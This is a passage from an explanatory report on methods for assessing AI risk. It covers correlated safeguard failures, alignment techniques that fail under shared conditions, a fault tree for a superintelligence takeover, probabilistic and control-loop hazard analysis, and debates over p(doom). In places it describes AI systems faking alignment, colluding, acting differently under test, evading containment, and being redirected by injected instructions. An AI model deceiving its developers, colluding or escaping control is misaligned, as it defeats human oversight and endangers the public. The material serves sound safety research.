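The rules and the judge failed almost independently, while the two judges missed nearly five times as many actions together as they would have if their failures were independent. This is good evidence for combining different kinds of safeguard. It does not prove that the judges share an internal defect, because some actions may be hard for any judge to assess. Yang found that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the connection between the judges' failures, depending on the method. Nobody in the study adapted their attacks to the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

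Models that answer questions also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one dataset, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

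These results matter for an operator who wants to replace the grid's checker with a language model. If the checker and the agent came from the same model, the checker would tend to miss the agent's mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this argument about AI systems that write, defend and test the same software. A checker that catches 90% of faults in general might then catch far fewer of the faults this agent produces.

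A safeguard may also be irrelevant to a danger. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) illustrates this with invented detection rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for an AI system in the text it processes. When the instructions are in the user's message, filters on the system's input and output cut the attack's success rate from 40% to 6%. When they are in a document that the system retrieves, the success rate falls only from 80% to 76%, because the input filter does not examine the document and so barely helps. It is therefore more useful to compare systems by how many layers cover each danger than by their total number of layers.

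### Do alignment techniques share failure modes?

AI companies have adopted the language of defence in depth. According to Dung and Mai, OpenAI lists it as a core principle of its approach to safety, and Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse. Dung and Mai asked whether the techniques that researchers propose for aligning AI would fail under the same conditions. They compared seven:

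- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another AI's ratings, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- Debate has AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
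- Iterated amplification has a person split a hard task among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined work and repeats the process.
- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals.

Dung and Mai use "failure mode" to mean a condition under which a technique has a real chance of failing, rather than the way it fails. They chose seven such conditions, including deceptive alignment and emergent misalignment. In deceptive alignment, a system behaves during training as if it had its developers' goals, although it has others. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, produces harmful behaviour in unrelated areas.

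Their summary table gives these verdicts:

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not or cannot pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Strong deceptive alignment appears early | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
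| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Emergent misalignment occurs | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Alignment training generalises in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

Of the 49 pairings, 27 are failures, 19 are not and three are unclear. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical entries, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. A company that stacked these three techniques would therefore have much less protection than one would expect from three defences. Debate and representation engineering look like a better combination, since dangerous generalisation is the only definite weakness they share. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, though nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general-purpose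 system.

Dung and Mai judged each pairing by reasoning from published research about how the technique works and whether the condition would undermine it. Unlike Yang, who studied safeguards for agents, they did not run the techniques together and count joint failures.

Experiments support some of the verdicts. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models trained with RLHF, so RLHF does not rule it out. Dung and Mai acknowledge that the question is open for RLAIF, but they infer the same weakness because the two kinds of training are so similar. The verdict that debate may fail with extremely capable systems rests partly on the analogy that gorillas could not judge a debate between humans, so humans might be unable to judge one between superintelligent systems. The worry is reasonable, but the analogy provides no estimate of how capable systems would have to be for debate to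 fail.

The table and the text also disagree in places. The table lists iterated amplification as withstanding deceptive alignment and collusion, but the text describes it as possibly prone to both. Counting both would give it four weaknesses instead of two, which weakens the claim that it is among the techniques with the fewest. The text counts extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the table marks this as unclear.

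A more basic problem is that Dung and Mai deliberately considered general failure modes, which can affect many techniques, and excluded those specific to one technique. This makes sense for finding common causes, but it also makes overlap more likely to appear. The share of failures in the table is therefore not an estimate of how often the techniques would fail together.

Techniques that share a failure condition may not fail on the same systems. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to deceptive alignment but miss different deceptive systems, in which case using both would help. The table gives no probability that any condition will arise, or that a technique will fail if it does. It also excludes monitoring, safety evaluations and governance. In the grid example, it would cover how the operator trained the agent but not the checker, the engineer or rollback.

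Dung and Mai accurately call their analysis highly exploratory. Its best-supported conclusion is that the techniques that need few resources and are most compatible with current practice depend on similar assumptions. This is a good reason to test techniques in combination, but it is a poor basis for calculating the probability of a catastrophe.

### A fault tree for a superintelligence catastrophe

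Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a disaster in which AI seizes control from humanity. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that goes through a "takeoff", improving itself or building better successors until the result is superintelligent, meaning significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The superintelligence then gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe.

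The top event has an AND gate with two branches, so it occurs only if a superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity and its actions are unsafe. Each branch requires three conditions, six in total. Barrett and Baum add possible interventions using influence diagrams, in which arrows show how a decision could affect an event.

| Condition | Interventions attached |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | None |
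| People create a seed AI | Boards that review risky research |
| Containment fails | Review boards, human enhancement, confinement, enforcement by other AI systems |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | Encouragement of safety research |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | None |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | None |

Confinement means restrictions built into the AI, such as allowing it only to answer questions. Human enhancement means improving people's abilities, perhaps through links between brains and computers, so that they can keep up with AI. Barrett and Baum warn that enhanced humans might themselves build an unsafe superintelligence. So an intervention can reduce the risk on one branch and increase it on another.

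Below the six conditions, the tree includes two ways a seed AI could arise, from a new design or from a complete emulation of a human brain. The emulation has an AND gate because it requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and running a simulation. Barrett and Baum consider three approaches to making goals safe: mathematical proof, guidance during the takeoff without proof, and anything else. Each approach can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, its theory is wrong, its implementation is wrong, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each failure can occur before or during the takeoff, which makes 30 basic events.

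Some gates are harder to classify as AND or OR. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into a seed AI, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to correction during the takeoff. They could not say whether developers would need only one of these or all four, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?".

The probability that safety fails depends heavily on whether any one of the four measures is enough or all four are necessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each measure fails half the time, independently. If any one is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If all four are necessary, safety fails when any one fails, with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. To determine which case applies, researchers would have to understand how the measures depend on one another; better estimates for the individual measures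 would not be enough.

Another gate seems to be a mistake. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail "or" if containment of the superintelligence fails, but they then explain that the AI gains its advantage if it takes off "and" people do not contain it. "And" makes more sense, because an AI that never becomes superintelligent does not need superintelligence containment. Calculating the risk with "or" would greatly overstate it.

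The tree also contains a common cause that its layout does not make obvious. A very fast takeoff would weaken defences on both main branches, because even enhanced humans would be too slow to limit it and trainers would have no chance to guide the AI's goals as it develops. Estimating the six conditions separately and multiplying them would therefore repeat the grid operator's mistake of ignoring the shared database.

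Barrett and Baum treat every event in the tree as true or false and assign no probabilities, because they judged many of the values too uncertain to quantify without much more research. The tree therefore cannot show how likely the catastrophe is, which branch contributes most, or whether review boards would do more good than confinement. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) later made an initial attempt to add numbers in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They used the model to represent a disagreement between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and found that differences in expert judgement could greatly change the estimated risk.

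Even without numbers, the tree makes disagreements easier to locate. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible and someone who thinks it would develop safe goals by itself both think the top event won't happen, but for different reasons, and new evidence might change only one of their minds. The tree is less useful for finding dangers that nobody has imagined. Barrett and Baum include several branches labelled "other", which keep the logic complete but don't identify anything specific for an analyst to investigate.

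### Time, feedback and gradual change

Ordinary fault trees ignore the order of events. In the grid example, damage to the copy of the earlier software matters if it happens before the engineer needs the copy, but an AND gate treats harmless damage the day after a successful rollback the same way unless the analyst words the event carefully. Nicoletti and colleagues leave time out of their method but mention extensions that include it, such as a "priority" AND gate, which requires events to happen in a particular order.

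Such gates would help describe the winter blackout, in which two changes made at different times combine with the loss of a power station. But, as with failure modes and effects analysis, an analyst would first have to think of that combination. Each change is sound by itself, so neither belongs under "the agent proposes a harmful change". Jackson and colleagues similarly criticise classical risk assessment for assuming that people can broadly identify and specify failures in advance, an assumption that fits AI systems in open-ended environments poorly.

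Fault trees also cannot represent feedback loops, because their lines run from causes to effects and never back. Suppose the grid operator retrains the agent on the changes that the engineer approved. The agent may become better at writing changes that look safe, including some that are not. The engineer then approves more unsafe changes, which become training data for the next version. An analyst can measure how often the engineer approves harmful changes this month and put that number in the tree, but the tree will not show why the number is rising. The analyst could draw a new tree every month, but would need some other method to work out how one month affects the next.

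A gradual change may have no obvious top event. In the slow loss of human influence that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, control does not pass to AI at any single moment. Barrett and Baum's tree excludes this kind of loss because it begins with a superintelligence that seizes control.

The same difficulty can arise on a small scale when safeguards weaken together. After several quiet years, the grid's engineer might read proposed changes less carefully, and the operator might stop testing rollback every month. If the engineer's failure probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 and rollback's from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected number of accidents would rise from 0.02 to 0.12 a year even without the shared database, although the fault tree's events and gates would be unchanged.

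## Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. Analysts break an accident into smaller events, usually with fault trees and event trees, and give each event a probability. The earlier estimate of one grid blackout every 50 years was a very small PRA with invented inputs. Real PRAs use inputs from accident records, tests and expert judgement.

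The probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate from past incidents because AI systems change every few months and the records are patchy. Airlines, by contrast, can count engine failures over millions of flights that used much the same engines. Jackson and colleagues, whose September 2026 paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts, point out that developers tend to publicise successes rather than failures. A database entry often shows that an incident happened but not what the AI contributed to it. As criminals build AI into their ordinary work, it also becomes harder to know how much damage they would have done without it.

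The many tests of AI mostly show whether a system can do something, and much less about how often people will use that ability or how much damage would follow. Some systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Uplift studies come closer to what a risk analyst needs. In one kind, novice hackers attempt a challenge with a model's help, and researchers measure how much better they do than without it.

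Expert judgement can fill gaps left by the other two sources. Nuclear engineers and terrorism researchers have long relied on it, but it is slow, expensive and prone to bias. Few people are experts in both AI and, for example, power grids. Experts also need data to calibrate their guesses, so their estimates are least reliable where the other sources are weakest.

### How many tests a small probability requires

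Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough trials that a system failing at rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*

To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials.

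The grid-maintenance agent makes 10,000 changes a year, so 3 million changes would take 300 years. Supporting even the estimate of one blackout every 50 years would take 150 years without a blackout.

Real tests seldom meet the conditions either. The trials must be independent, which a thousand slightly reworded requests are not. The tests must also resemble real use, and strictly speaking, the count must restart with each new version of the model.

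PRA can help with this because the smaller events are more common than the accident. An operator who planted 1,000 faulty changes in a test copy of the grid's software could measure the checker's 10% failure rate to within about two percentage points. The operator could also run all three safeguards on the same 1,000 changes. About two would get past all of them if the safeguards failed independently, compared with about 52 if they shared the faulty database. But if the test copy had a correct database, the test would not reveal these shared failures.

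### The Reactor Safety Study and its stated uncertainty

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, also had too few disasters at commercial reactors to estimate their frequency by counting. Its analysts instead combined failure rates for pumps, valves and people. They estimated that a given reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years, and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. For 100 reactors together, they estimated that accidents killing 1,000 or more people would happen about once in a million years, roughly as often as meteorite strikes that deadly.

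In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis examined the study for the Commission. The group thought the method was sound and wanted regulators to use it more. But it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the study's margins of error were far too small. The reasons included sparse data, questionable statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

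Nuclear engineers kept the method, and they were probably right to. But the study's margins of error were far too narrow, even though it analysed machines with known parts and well-understood physics. Anyone who puts a margin of error on the probability of an AI catastrophe has much less information to work with.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for general-purpose AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, designed a version of PRA for systems that do not divide neatly into parts with known failure rates. The assessor starts with a list of the system's "aspects" instead of its components. The list has four groups:

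- Capabilities, or what the system can do. The grid agent can write control software.
- Domain knowledge, or what it knows about. The grid agent knows about power systems.
- Affordances, or what its tools and permissions allow. The grid agent can install changes.
- Impact domains, or the parts of the world it could affect. For the grid agent, the main one is the electricity supply.

The assessor considers harm from competence as well as from incompetence. A grid agent might set a safety limit wrongly, or it might be so good at explaining its changes that the engineer stops checking them. The list is meant to keep assessors from considering only widely discussed dangers.

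Next, the assessor traces pathways from the aspects to harm, working both forwards and backwards. Working backwards from a regional blackout, an assessor might ask what could suddenly unbalance the grid. One possible cause is too many customers losing their connection at once, so the assessor would then ask which programs can disconnect customers and whether the agent can alter several of them. This gives a reasonable chance of finding the winter blackout, which appeared in neither the failure-mode table nor the simple fault tree, though the assessor must still think to ask about programs acting together.

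The assessor then estimates the likelihood and severity of each pathway in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, using standard scales and reference examples. Wisakanto and colleagues consider exact probabilities unrealistic for events without a history. For the grid, one band might run from one blackout in 100 years to one in ten, and the next from one in ten years to one a year. The estimate of 0.02 blackouts a year falls in the first band, but including the faulty database raises it to 0.52, which falls in the second. Even coarse bands can therefore show the effect of a common cause, provided the assessor has thought of it.

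Bands become less informative when they are combined. If a blackout occurs between 0.01 and 0.1 times a year and kills between 10 and 100 people, the expected toll is anywhere from 0.1 to 10 deaths a year, a hundredfold range. The operator might well make different decisions at the two ends of that range.

Finally, a workbook collects the estimates into a report card, grouped by aspect, alongside a record of the evidence and assumptions behind each one. The record is more valuable than the report card because a reader who disagrees with an estimate can find the assumption responsible and change it. The report card alone could make educated guesses look like measurements.

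### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyberattack

Cybercrime is common enough that analysts can start from real losses. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattack for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Each model combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. The attackers range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to government hackers who steal secrets, and two of the models cover sabotage of infrastructure such as power facilities.

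Every model multiplies four factors. Invented figures for a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, show how this works:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 |
| Attacks per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 4% | 6% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $40 million | $202.5 million |

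AI raises each factor by only half, but the damage becomes about five times as large.

To estimate the chance of success, the analysts divide an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics. The attacker must succeed at every step in the model, so the analysts multiply together the probabilities of success at each step, given success at the one before. If the probabilities for three steps are 50%, 40% and 20%, the attack has a 4% chance of success. If AI raised the first probability to 60% and the second to 50%, that chance would rise to 6%.

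The figures without AI come from crime statistics, case studies and security companies' reports, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. For the figures with AI, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how quickly the fastest human team solved each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that a model must find, exploit or repair. The researchers then asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task.

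The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine made these estimates for the model of ransomware attacks on small companies. For every question, they gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their reasons in a workshop and then answered again. Each expert faced about 50 questions for one model, because there were ten factors and five tasks per benchmark. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts.

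A computer then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values at random from the experts' ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so if an expert is pessimistic about everything, the whole run reflects that. The output is a range of possible losses instead of a single figure.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage. An AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks increased it considerably more. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor explained the increase across the models.

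Murray and colleagues advise against using the dollar amounts for decisions, and there are good reasons not to take them literally. One human expert estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently ignoring the baseline. Another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These errors multiply, so halving the number of groups, the number of attacks and the damage per attack gives one-eighth of the total. For the ransomware model, the human experts' estimated increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'.

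The benchmarks also fit some steps poorly. Neither tests whether an AI can trick an employee into revealing a password, so performance on technical hacking tasks stands in for that ability in the models. The models include only economic damage. They are a serious attempt to estimate how AI changes a familiar crime, but they do not estimate the chance of an attack unlike any in the records.

### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

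A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events or quantities, with arrows from each one to those it influences. Each event or quantity has a set of probabilities that depend on whatever points to it. When an analyst learns something about one part of the network, the probabilities elsewhere change.

In the grid example, arrows would run from the shared database to the checker, the engineer and rollback. Before any evidence arrives, the probability that the shared cause affects a given harmful change is 5%. The checker passes 14.5% of harmful changes, so if the operator discovers that it has passed one, the probability that the shared cause affected that change rises to 0.05 ÷ 0.145, or about 34%. If the engineer has approved the change too, the probability rises to about 72%, so the operator should prepare for a blackout instead of relying on rollback.

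SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but Murray and colleagues simplified them to calculate overall damage. The simplified models cannot show how success at one step of an attack changes the odds of success at another, which is the kind of question the grid operator just answered.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when a risk has become intolerable. AI companies already publish thresholds, but most describe what a model can do. Microsoft's "high" level, for example, applies when a model gives "meaningful uplift" to attackers of low to medium skill, but it doesn't specify how much uplift is meaningful, how many attackers would use it or how well their targets could defend themselves. The AI company Magic is more specific. One of its criteria is that the model makes it at least ten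 times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure.

The proposed networks would include a model's abilities, attackers' behaviour and defenders' countermeasures. A threshold could then be a probability of harm, such as a 1% chance in a year that AI-assisted email fraud causes more than $1 billion in extra losses. This example is hypothetical, because the proposal uses email fraud to illustrate the method and does not settle on a threshold. Passing the threshold might lead to an audit or a pause in deployment.

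The two approaches suit different decisions. A scenario model shows which steps of an attack AI makes easier, so defenders can see where to spend money. A threshold network is better for deciding whether to release a model, because it covers defences as well as attacks. But analysts must estimate many probabilities to build one. If an event and its ten causes are all yes-or-no, there are 1,024 combinations of causes, and each needs its own probability unless the analysts simplify. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly show attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

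### Unsolved problems and the European requirement

Jackson and colleagues report in the workshop paper that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent. That assumption is hard to defend for AI, since a model that gets better at writing malicious software probably also gets better at hiding it. But ten inputs form 45 pairs that might be related, and estimating the relationship for every pair could add more uncertainty than it removes.

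Coverage is another problem, because a model that includes only some routes to harm gives only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound may be enough for choosing between two safeguards, but it can't show that a system's risk is below a limit, since the routes that the analysts left out could be the worst ones.

Validating a model of AI catastrophe is harder still, because nobody can check it against past records as insurers check a flood model against records of floods. Experts at the workshop suggested partial checks, such as varying an uncertain input to see whether the conclusion changes, or comparing one step of a model with a controlled trial. They also favoured building several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. If the models disagree about the total damage but all rank the same safeguard first, the ranking deserves more trust than the totals. However,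 models that rely on the same benchmarks and experts could agree because they share the same mistakes. Using simulated experts raises another difficulty, since an AI system would be helping to estimate the danger of AI systems like itself.

These gaps matter legally in the European Union. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act applies to companies that sign it. Its Measure 3.3 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to use "state of the art" methods to model systemic risks, but does not define those methods. According to Jackson and colleagues, experts have reached no consensus on them either. Two companies could therefore both claim to comply, one with a detailed simulation and the other with a much simpler analysis, and a regulator would struggle to compare their results.

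### The dispute over numbers

Murray and colleagues published their estimates partly so that other experts could see exactly where they disagree. This is useful because two people who both call a risk "serious" may have in mind probabilities that differ a hundredfold. Numbers can also change a decision, as they did when the grid operator had to choose between a more careful engineer and an independent safeguard.

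Public debate about AI mostly uses a different kind of number, p(doom), which is a person's best guess at the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. These guesses vary widely, and some researchers reject them altogether. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put his at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, considers any figure a wild guess. Some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The guesses also cover different periods. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. It also describes a project in which AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills around a billion people by 2050 below 5%.

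*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a concerned group put the risk of existential catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Lohn suspects that some of this disagreement arises because people use one number to answer several questions. For example, if you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one side in six has a star. The evidence for rolling a star is therefore worth 1/6, which Lohn calls belief. As many as four sides could have a star, which gives a plausibility of 4/6. If you guess that the hidden sides are like the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.

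An expert who says 25% could mean that there is strong evidence against a catastrophe and some evidence for it, or that there is almost no evidence either way. In Lohn's example of the second case, belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%. A government might prepare defences in the first case and fund research in the second. Asking experts for both belief and plausibility would show how much of an answer reflects ignorance, though not which expert is right.

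The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more strongly. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that nobody has the past cases or the theory needed to calculate such a probability. They reposted the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new introduction calling p(doom) a disguise for vague intuitions and fears. They object that governments may trust these figures as they would a forecast from a tested model. They do not reject forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel of AI forecasters.

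More data will not necessarily settle how likely an AI catastrophe is. A discussion on the website LessWrong, *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, considers two theories, one in which AI deceives its developers and causes disaster and another in which institutions keep it safe. If both predict everything people have observed so far, the observations cannot favour either, and someone who started 20% confident in disaster should still be 20% confident. This reasoning is correct, but it applies only while the theories make the same predictions. Researchers can look for predictions on which the theories differ, such as whether models deceive people more often as they become more capable.

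Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* similarly separates "proximate" estimates, such as those of the conditions in which models behave deceptively, from the "ultimate" figure for doom. Researchers can check proximate estimates against what happens. Harford values forecasts of smaller losses, such as an AI accident that kills a thousand people, for the same reason, and because we may also learn something about larger losses from them. However, a good record on small accidents would not show that a forecaster understands extinction.

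Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who have long experience of environmental debates but claim no special expertise in AI, want people to examine the pathways and mathematics behind "seemingly precise" claims of catastrophe. One of their examples is a 2025 RAND Corporation study that, they say, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to kill everyone. They ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could not also build more warheads.

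This is a good objection, and a careful PRA should provoke objections like it, since the assessor has to write down what the AI can do at each step. It counts much more against a p(doom) figure with no stated pathway to catastrophe than against SaferAI's models, which deal with the misuse by criminals and governments that the two writers think deserves more attention. They also say that the debate has focused too much on far-fetched routes to extinction. They may be right, but the lack of a reliable probability does not show that they are, because a risk that nobody can measure could be larger or smaller than the guesses.

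## Hazard analysis of control loops (STPA)

Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for hazards in the commands and feedback that pass between the parts of a system. They work out which commands could put the system in a hazardous state, and then why a person or a program might give those commands. Unlike probabilistic risk assessment, STPA does not involve estimating how likely an accident is.

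### Safety as a control problem

STPA grew out of Leveson's theory that accidents come from inadequate control as well as from broken parts. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and based on the assumption that accidents start when a component fails or when operating conditions drift until one fails. Her examples include fault trees, bow ties, standard probabilistic risk assessment and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which chemical engineers check a plant for deviations such as "no flow" in a pipe.

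Broken parts still cause accidents, but Leveson thinks other causes have become more important since the 1970s. Software does not wear out, and the accidents it contributes to mostly come from flawed requirements. Operators who once controlled machinery directly by following a procedure now mostly supervise automation, and many of their mistakes come from confusion about what it is doing.

Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once confirmed this in tests, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene and the catalyst reacted and produced gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a connected vessel rose above its maximum level.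 To keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, an automatic system closed the route to it, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

According to Leveson, the protective equipment worked as designed until the vessels burst. The operators had turned up the heat when the reactor was already too hot because they thought it was warming too slowly. Nobody had trained them to start up the plant, and their instruments did not show how quickly the temperature was rising.

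Leveson's criticism of the older tools is a little too sweeping. An analyst can put a design flaw in a fault tree, and the grid's tree includes a checker with no test for a certain kind of fault. Someone at Moerdijk could have written "protection system traps gas" under "pressure too high", but only if they had already thought of it. A list of parts that might stop working is unlikely to help an analyst think of a device that does its job at the wrong moment.

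In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) likewise trace accidents in modern aircraft to safety requirements that did not deal with every hazard. They write that none of these accidents happened because engineers failed to check that the aircraft met its requirements. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger from a single faulty sensor, so the design allowed the failure of one part to become deadly.

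Leveson describes control as a loop. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands to a controlled process and receives feedback about its state. The controller uses this feedback to update its process model, which is its picture of the process. A program may store the model in a few variables, while a person keeps it in mind. Accidents become likely when the model is wrong, as it was for the Moerdijk operators, who believed that a runaway reaction was impossible.

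### The four steps, applied to the rollback command

The analysts begin with losses and hazards. For the grid-maintenance agent, the losses are a long blackout and the deaths it could cause. Three hazards are enough for an example:

- H1: In a power shortage, the grid's programs would together disconnect far too many customers.
- H2: Power flows on the grid are unstable.
- H3: Substations are running versions of the software that do not work together.

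The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint that the system must satisfy. H1, for instance, becomes the rule that the programs together must never disconnect many more customers than a shortage requires.

Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and who hears back. As a table, a simple version for the grid looks like this:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
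| Managers | Set the rules for approving and rolling back changes | Monthly incident reports |
| Engineer | Approves or rejects changes, orders a rollback | The checker's results, alarms from the grid |
| Agent | Proposes changes and installs approved ones | The engineer's decisions, error logs |
| Grid software | Disconnects customers, adjusts power flows | Measurements from substations |

Even before going further, an analyst might notice that nobody in the right-hand column finds out how two programs would act together.

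In the third step, the analysts examine each command for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways: it is missing, it is wrong for the situation, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. The engineer's rollback command can be unsafe in all four ways.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The engineer does not order a rollback when two recent changes would together disconnect too many customers | H1 |
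| Wrong | The engineer rolls back a change that a later change depends on | H3 |
| Badly timed | The engineer orders a rollback only after power flows have become too unstable for it to help | H2 |
| Wrong duration | The engineer halts a rollback when only half the substations have the earlier software | H3 |

The second and fourth rows are useful because they show that rollback can create a new hazard, whereas people tend to think of it as purely protective. In the earlier analyses, rollback could only succeed or fail.

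The last step is to find loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. The first row describes the months before the winter blackout. The engineer does not roll back the two changes because nothing has gone wrong yet, so no alarm has sounded. Regularly simulating a power shortage with all the programs running together, and reporting how many customers they disconnect, could provide the missing feedback.

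An analyst using STPA identifies the winter blackout by starting from the hazard. The analyst still has to write down H1, but a grid engineer is much more likely to think of "we disconnect too many customers" than of two particular programs acting at the same moment.

Analysts also look for scenarios in which a correct command has no effect. Suppose the rollback function waits until power flows have been stable for five minutes before it installs anything, because replacing software on an unstable grid could make matters worse. An unusual surge of power arrives from a neighbouring region, and a recently changed program responds by making the flows swing back and forth. The program meets its specification, which did not mention such surges. The alarm sounds, and the engineer identifies the change within a minute and orders a rollback. But the program is still running and keeps the flows unstable,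 so the function never installs the earlier version and the region loses power.

Every part worked as specified. The grid's fault tree includes the event "the blackout spreads before rollback finishes", but an analyst could assign that event a probability without learning about the waiting rule. A monthly test of the rollback function would not reveal the rule either, because the operator would run the test on a stable grid, where the function would pass.

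Removing the rule would bring back the danger it was meant to prevent. It might be better to require that the earlier software keep running on spare computers, so that a rollback only has to switch to them. The switch would be a new command, which the analysts would have to examine in the same four ways.

### Google's experience and a fertiliser plant

Google has published more about its use of STPA than most companies. It first used the method in 2020, according to conference slides (USENIX, 2025). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), which applies the method to the most advanced AI systems, cites the results of an early pilot at Google. Two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Google judged that finding them at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

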